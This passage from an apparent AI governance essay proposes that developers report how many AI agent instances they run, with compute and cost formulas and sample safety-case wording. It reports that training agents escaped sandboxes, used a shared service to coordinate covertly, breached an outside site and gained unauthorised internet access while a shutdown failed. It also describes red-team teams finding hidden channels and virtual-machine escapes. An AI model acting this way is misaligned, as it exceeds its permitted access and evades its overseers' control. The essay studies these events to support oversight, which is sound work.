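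OpenAI had evidence against the isolation assumption before July. Agents had built a message board during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of that activity. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages through the shared service, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, heavy use by agents took the service down. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found, rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were communicating through the service again on 8 July.

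Running many agents therefore made the problem easier to notice, but Clymer and colleagues' limit on the risk from repeated attempts didn't apply because OpenAI restarted the tests. A reviewer should ask when a developer last found evidence against an assumption, and whether anyone revised the safety case or test plan in response.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's August report includes a plan to close off routes to the internet, put stronger barriers around each sandbox, and isolate or replace the services that agents share. OpenAI also wanted to monitor agents' reasoning wherever they have tools. Staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI was developing triggers for escalation, including unauthorised contact between agents.

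By the autumn, OpenAI was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident, the new monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

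An alert helps only if someone stops the agents quickly. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training and asked a public chatbot questions. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the monitor detected this in under 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and staff ended the run about two and a half hours later. A delay that long is more serious with many agents. In July, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the main board's first message.

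OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. Frontier training and most evaluations now run without live internet access and use stored copies of web pages instead. Agents can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. The separation isn't complete, because staff still need connections to run and monitor the experiments.

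OpenAI also began testing its barriers with groups of agents. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how teams of its strongest models attacked isolated copies of its infrastructure. Diario TI reports that these teams had access to code and configuration details and found hidden communication channels and ways out of virtual machines. OpenAI also reported contact between supposedly isolated tasks. Clubic reports that OpenAI now requires a simulated attack campaign before each frontier training run. Outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

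These tests are much closer to the July configuration than a test of one agent would be, because a team can look for a channel from both ends. They may still differ in scale, so a reviewer should compare the size of the testing team with the number of agents in the training run. OpenAI also included this kind of testing in its November account.

### No stated limit on the number of instances

OpenAI's August plan sets no limit on the number of instances, and neither do the October changes described above. The nearest equivalents are the rule about authorised contact, which could keep groups small, and tools that let staff halt every evaluation of a given type. In August, OpenAI wrote that its official collaboration tool lets a model start "a small number" of subagents, but it gave no figure. The November account and whatever replaces the Preparedness Framework are the places to check for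 a limit in OpenAI's current arrangements.

There is a reasonable case for having no limit. Developers need many runs to measure rare behaviour, and the number of agents matters much less if the barriers work. But no barrier is perfect, and each additional agent increases the chance that at least one will get through.

A developer could run the same total number of agents but limit how many share each service. In July, all the agents that used the main board could reach the same copy of the software service. If OpenAI had divided 20,000 agents evenly among 200 separate copies, a board on any one copy could have reached at most 100 agents, unless someone found a way to link the copies. This wouldn't make a first escape less likely, but it would limit how many agents could learn from it. A safety case could also state the largest number of instances that can reach one another if a single barrier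 fails, and reviewers could check that figure.

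## Calculating and stating the number of instances

Researchers who study groups of AI agents have asked developers for better tests, closer monitoring and clearer limits on risk. Some of these requests would be hard to meet without knowing how many instances are running, but none of the requests described below would require a developer to publish that number. The fields and sample wordings later in this section are therefore new proposals, which a drafter can adapt.

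### What researchers have asked for

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls for tests of dangerous emergent behaviour, which a group of agents shows but no member shows alone. In one of its examples, a system that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that makes new chemicals might together design dangerous compounds that none of them could design alone. The report says experiments with many instances are very expensive, and suggests starting with smaller groups or less advanced agents. It also warns that some measures of emergent behaviour may depend on information about deployed agents that outsiders don't have. Publishing the number of instances would supply a small part of that information.

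*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) says that analysing single agents can't ensure that a group is safe, even if one organisation controls them all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that governance has to target the whole system, because its failures "do not decompose across individual agents". If so, a developer has to describe the system, including the number of agents, because a system of 5 agents may behave quite differently from one of 5,000.

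Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, come closest to asking for a number. They argue that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents that each lack it, and that the network's intelligence may grow with the number of agents and how much they interact. They propose that such agents work inside a controlled market where every agent, including those created by other agents, has a registered identity tied to a legal owner, so the market's operator could count them. Automatic controls would slow or stop activity if, for example, one agent started creating new agents very quickly.

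That brake responds to how fast the number of agents grows, not to the total. It might not have activated in the July 2026 incident, because it applies to agents that create other agents, and OpenAI launched those agents itself. Another proposed trigger, a rapid rise in interactions between agents, would have been more likely to activate.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, suggest that developers testing a model should ask what "an actor with given resources" could get out of it in a given time, rather than what the model can do. The answer depends on the number of instances, since money buys running time and the deadline determines how much of it the actor must use at once.

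Goemans, Altman and colleagues give evidence that extra computing power can improve a model's results. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A small Qwen model matched larger reasoning models by combining many attempts at an answer. They want researchers to measure gains like these, though they don't ask for a count of instances. They also consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what extra computing power can achieve. They reply that more people will be able to do dangerous things even if that limit doesn't change.

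Critics of the frameworks have concentrated on vague wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

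Stelling and colleagues want developers to pair measurable signs of risk with measurable standards for safeguards, so that a change in one requires a change in the other. The number of instances would suit this scheme well because developers can measure it daily. For example, a developer that exceeded 10,000 concurrent instances might have to show that its monitors still catch 99% of planted misbehaviour.

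Anthropic's current policy allows for such a rule. In its threshold for automated research, the company notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or "easier-to-measure" thresholds that require milder versions of the same safeguards.

### Calculating the number from computing power

The largest number of instances that a developer can run at once is roughly

N = F/r

where F is the number of tokens per second that all its chips can generate, and r is the number that each instance generates per second. Take an invented developer with 10,000 chips for running models. Each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second, shared among the instances it serves, and each instance generates 50. F is then 20 million, and N is 400,000.

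This result is sensitive to details that a reader may not know. Each row below changes one fact in the example.

| Change | Instances |
| :- | :- |
| None | 400,000 |
| Each chip serves fewer instances, generating 1,000 tokens a second in total and 100 for each instance | 100,000 |
| Instances spend half their time waiting for other programs | 800,000 |
| Chips spend a quarter of their time reading input instead of generating text | 300,000 |
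| Customers use 70% of the chips' capacity | 120,000 |

A developer can make each instance faster by running fewer on each chip, but each chip then generates less text overall. In the example, the 100,000 fast instances produce half as much text as the 400,000 slow ones, although there are only a quarter as many. A count of instances is therefore much more informative if the developer also states their speed.

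Waiting, by contrast, raises the count. An agent that has started a long experiment generates nothing until the results arrive, so its chip can serve other agents. The developer still has to store the waiting agent's context, and a shortage of memory may keep the real number below 800,000.

Outsiders rarely know F, but they can estimate it from a training run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, while generating a token takes about two. If chips were equally efficient at both, those that trained a model on T tokens in D seconds could generate 3T tokens in the same time. This gives

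N ≈ 3T/(Dr).

The number of weights cancels out, so an outsider doesn't need to know the size of the model. For a hypothetical training run of 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, with r at 50, the formula gives about 208,000 instances. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train, and if they are a fifth as efficient, the figure falls to about 42,000. The estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning after the main training run and any chips the developer has bought since. It is precise enough to distinguish thousands of instances from millions, but not to check whether a developer is within a limit.

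### From capacity to what ran

A developer can calculate from computing power how many instances could run, but to count those that did run, it needs a log of when each instance started and stopped, including any helpers that an instance launched. Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, with central logs of all critical AI development activities. Such logs could provide the count if they record each instance separately.

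If a developer knows how many instances it starts but not how many run at once, it can calculate the average number running by multiplying the number started per hour by the average number of hours each one runs. For example, starting 600 instances an hour that run for two hours each gives an average of 1,200 at once. The peak can be far higher than the average. An average of 100 concurrent instances over a week amounts to 16,800 instance-hours, but 2,000 concurrent instances could use the same total in about eight and a half hours.

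In September 2026, Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 agents on one internal platform. The scale this implies depends on how long the agents ran. If 30,000 agents worked around the clock, they would use about 5 million instance-hours a week. If 30,000 started each day and ran for an hour each, an average of about 1,250 would be running at once, for a total of 210,000 instance-hours a week.

At the invented speeds above, 30,000 agents running at once would occupy 750 chips. Even a count this high can be a small part of what a large developer could run, so a reviewer should ask for the developer's capacity as well as the count.

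### Calculating the number from cost

A cost limit instead restricts total running time. Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year and an instance costs $10 an hour (both figures are invented). Anthropic's limit of five times the cost of the staff then allows $5 million a year per researcher. Running one instance all year (8,760 hours) costs $87,600, so about 57 instances can run continuously in place of each researcher.

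The same $5 million buys 500,000 instance-hours, enough for 250 instances to work 2,000 hours each, about the length of a human working year.

The hourly price matters more than anything else in this calculation. At $50 an hour, only 11 instances could run continuously per researcher, while at $2 an hour, 285 could. A reviewer can check a claimed price against the speed of the instances. At 50 tokens a second, an instance generates 180,000 tokens an hour, so $10 an hour works out at about $56 per million tokens. If the developer's own cost were $5 per million, an instance would cost 90 cents an hour and about 634 could run per researcher. (This ignores the cost of reading input, which can be large for agents that work through long documents.)

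A calculation can account for both chips and money by treating them as separate limits. Suppose that the invented developer has 1,000 researchers and that its customers use 70% of its chips' capacity. Its chips can run 120,000 instances for internal work at any moment, and the cost clause allows 500 million instance-hours a year. Within both limits, it could run about 57,000 instances all year, or all 120,000 for a little under six months. A document would have to give both limits to show the peak number of instances and the total instance-hours for the year.

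The method is the same for a weapons or cyber threshold, but the calculation uses the attacker's budget and chips. A developer may therefore need several instance counts for one model.

### Six fields

Most comparisons between a test and a deployment need only six facts. The table gives them for a hypothetical developer over one month, at $10 per instance-hour.

| Field | Largest test | Internal deployment in March |
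| :- | :- | :- |
| Peak concurrent instances | 200 | 12,000, with an enforced limit of 15,000 |
| Total instance-hours | 6,000 | 1.1 million |
| Budget | $60,000 | $11 million |
| Communication | All 200 shared a message board | Teams of up to 50 share a channel, with no authorised contact between teams |
| Shared goal | One research project | Separate tasks for each team |
| Event that forces a review | Not applicable | Peak above 15,000, contact among more than 200 instances, or a halving of the price |

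The entries should also make clear whether each number is a measurement, an enforced limit or an estimate, and which model it concerns.

A reviewer can compare the columns to see which conclusions the test supports. The test is fairly strong evidence about coordination, because the largest authorised team in the deployment has 50 members and testers gave 200 instances a shared goal. If two teams found a way to communicate, they would have at most 100 members between them, which is still within the tested size.

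The test is much weaker for rare failures. Suppose testers saw no serious misbehaviour in 6,000 instance-hours. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,000 instance-hours (at 95% confidence). At that rate, there would be about 550 incidents over 1.1 million instance-hours. To rule out a rate that high, the developer would need far more testing, or monitoring data from the deployment.

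The field for a shared goal is easy to fill in badly because two teams can have different assignments and still pursue the same goal. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents did this when they all tried to understand the same scorer. A drafter should therefore record what the instances' instructions and rewards have in common, as well as their tasks.

In the last field, the developer commits to a point at which the safety case stops applying. Without it, a safety case written for 12,000 instances could remain in force when the developer runs 100,000.

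### A threshold rewritten

Anthropic's condition for replacing its research staff already has a cost limit. Adding the six fields might produce this:

> Our models cross this threshold if any arrangement of them could do the work of all our research scientists and research engineers for a year. We include every arrangement that fits on the computing power we own or rent and costs at most five times as much as the staff. The instances may communicate freely and pursue one goal. Each risk report will state the peak number of concurrent instances and the total instance-hours that these limits allow, and the same figures for the largest group we tested. We will reassess within 30 days if either allowed figure doubles.

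The numbers appear only in the risk report. For the hypothetical developer with 1,000 researchers, the report would give a peak of 120,000 instances and a total of 500 million instance-hours a year. If the developer's largest test used 200 instances for 30 hours, readers could compare the figures and see how much of the conclusion depends on extrapolation.

The developer can narrow that gap without running 120,000 instances in a test. It could give 57 instances one researcher's job for a few weeks, then give 570 instances the work of a team of ten. If the larger group did no better per researcher than the smaller one, that would be some evidence against gains from still larger groups. The developer would still need to argue about how teams work together, which is hard to test in advance.

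"Own or rent" means that the developer must already have the chips, but a company can rent more within weeks. A stricter version would also include computing power that the developer has ordered or could obtain within six months.

### A safety case claim rewritten

In the 2024 template for cyberattacks, a test of one instance could support a claim about an attacker who runs several. A developer could close that gap as follows:

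> A technical non-expert who spends up to $1,000 over three weeks cannot use this model to attack critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could, however they arrange the instances. On 1 March, $1,000 bought 100 instance-hours. We tested one instance for 100 hours, 5 concurrent instances for 20 hours each, and 20 concurrent instances for 5 hours each. Each group shared notes and worked towards one goal. All three arrangements scored below the apprentice's level. We will reopen this claim if the price of an instance-hour halves, or if we find users combining accounts to get round our limits.

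This version divides the same total hours among different numbers of instances, so it can show whether dividing the work helps. Twenty instances with five hours each might do worse than one instance with 100 hours if the attack has to proceed in a fixed order, but better if the work is mostly a search for weak points. Either result gives the reviewer some evidence about larger budgets.

The calculation should use the lowest price available to the attacker. A flat-rate subscription may provide many more hours than paying by the token, and a free trial provides some for nothing. If $1,000 buys 1,000 instance-hours at that lowest price, the tests above used a tenth of the instance-hours the attacker could.

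Two of the missing premises still need separate claims. The developer has to estimate how many such people would try, for example "no more than 10,000 a year", and explain where the estimate comes from. It also has to account for attackers who have more money or have stolen the weights, since neither the $1,000 budget nor the account limits apply to them.

### Objections to stating a number

Stated numbers go out of date quickly. The sample wordings reduce this problem, but don't remove it, by stating limits as a budget and requiring a review after a proportional change. If the price of an instance-hour halved every six months, the developer would have to review the cyber claim twice a year, and a developer with dozens of such claims would find this burdensome. A less burdensome response is to test at a larger budget than the threat requires, such as $4,000 instead of $1,000, and require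 a review when the price falls far enough to use up that margin.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because a count reveals something about a company's resources. If a competitor knew that a developer ran 120,000 instances at 50 tokens a second each, it could infer a capacity of at least 6 million tokens a second for internal work. OpenAI withheld details of how many agents it had launched, even in its report on the July 2026 incident.

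However, developers have disclosed sensitive figures when they wanted to. In November 2026, OpenAI published internal measurements of how well its models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the concern. But securities law may make it hard for Anthropic to release comparable scores during the quiet period after its share offering, which lasts until 14 December, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Disclosing a count of instances could raise the same difficulty.

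A developer could also publish a ratio instead of a count. For example, it could state that its largest test used one sixtieth of its peak number of instances, which would show the gap between test and deployment without revealing either number. Outside reviewers could check the exact figures in private, as METR did with other confidential evidence at Anthropic.

Developers may try to game any fixed limit. A developer allowed to run 15,000 concurrent instances could run 14,999, or half as many at twice the speed. It could also count an instance and its 50 helpers as a single agent. Recording both the peak and the total helps with the first two methods, and counting every helper deals with the third. The budget is a useful further check, because a developer has to pay for computing power however it describes the work. If reported instance-hours stay level while spending on internal computing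 triples, a reviewer should ask what the extra spending was for.

Outside scoring could make gaming worse if it gives developers credit for stating any number. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether frameworks contain commitments, not how good those commitments are. Under such scoring, a developer could get credit for a limit of ten million instances that it would never reach.

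The law can also discourage precision. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes "15,000 concurrent instances" in its framework instead of "large-scale" makes a violation easier to identify. This is a reason for legislators to ask for the figure directly, instead of letting each developer decide how much legal risk to take.

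A developer's limits don't apply to someone who steals the model. At the hypothetical speeds used above, a thief with 1,000 chips could run 40,000 instances. The developer should therefore separately estimate how many instances a thief could run, based on the number of chips they could plausibly obtain, and shouldn't present this estimate as a limit.

Others might be able to restrict the thief. Goemans, Altman and colleagues discuss how cloud companies could monitor for unusual patterns of computing use. They doubt that misuse would always stand out from ordinary heavy use, and they describe legal and commercial obstacles, including customers' privacy. This monitoring also wouldn't catch a state that used its own chips instead of a cloud company's.

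These objections are weaker against reporting figures afterwards than against writing them into a threshold. A developer that concludes its deployment is safe has already made an assumption about scale, and reporting a dated, approximate number at least lets others see that assumption.

### Perplexity as an alternative

OpenAI's proposal for capability limits based mainly on perplexity would avoid counting instances. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki suggested that developers promise not to cross such limits until they could monitor AI behaviour better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, endorsed successive capability thresholds and called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ".

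To measure perplexity, testers give a model text that it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. If the text has T tokens and the model assigns probability pᵢ to token i, then

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T).

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score about 0.69. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's figures, which come from code in the company's internal codebase. thezvi quotes the figure that Microsoft then published for its own model on the same data. The last column converts each score into a typical probability (a geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms.

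| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The formula depends only on the weights and the text, so neither the number of instances nor step-by-step reasoning affects the score. thezvi observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as nearly equal, even though GPT-5.2 could reason at length.

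A perplexity limit doesn't depend on the number of instances, which is an advantage for some purposes. The limit stays the same when prices fall, and a developer can't get under it by dividing its agents into smaller groups. It also offers some protection against theft, because nobody can steal a model that the developer hasn't trained. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki as saying that perplexity could work as a shared benchmark "regardless of the degree of automation" in AI development. Developers wouldn't have to work out how much of a speed-up came from AI, which is one of the hardest parts of applying a rate-of-progress threshold.

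More instances can still affect perplexity indirectly. If thousands of them find better training methods, the next model will have lower perplexity. A perplexity limit would detect their work only after it had succeeded, while counting the instances doing research could give earlier warning.

The proposal is also far from a working rule. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. According to Exame (2026), the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the ceiling he wants developers to adopt. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

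Comparing developers is difficult too, because they divide text into tokens differently and use different test data. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because it divided text the same way and had access to OpenAI's test set. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other developers might need to report bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text per byte instead of per token.

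A shared standard could combine a perplexity limit with a count of instances by requiring developers to state the scale at which they demonstrated their monitoring. If a model was beyond the perplexity limit, each developer could run only as many concurrent instances of it as its monitoring had covered in the demonstration. A developer that had shown its monitors working on 5,000 instances could run 5,000, but would have to repeat the demonstration at a larger scale before running 50,000.
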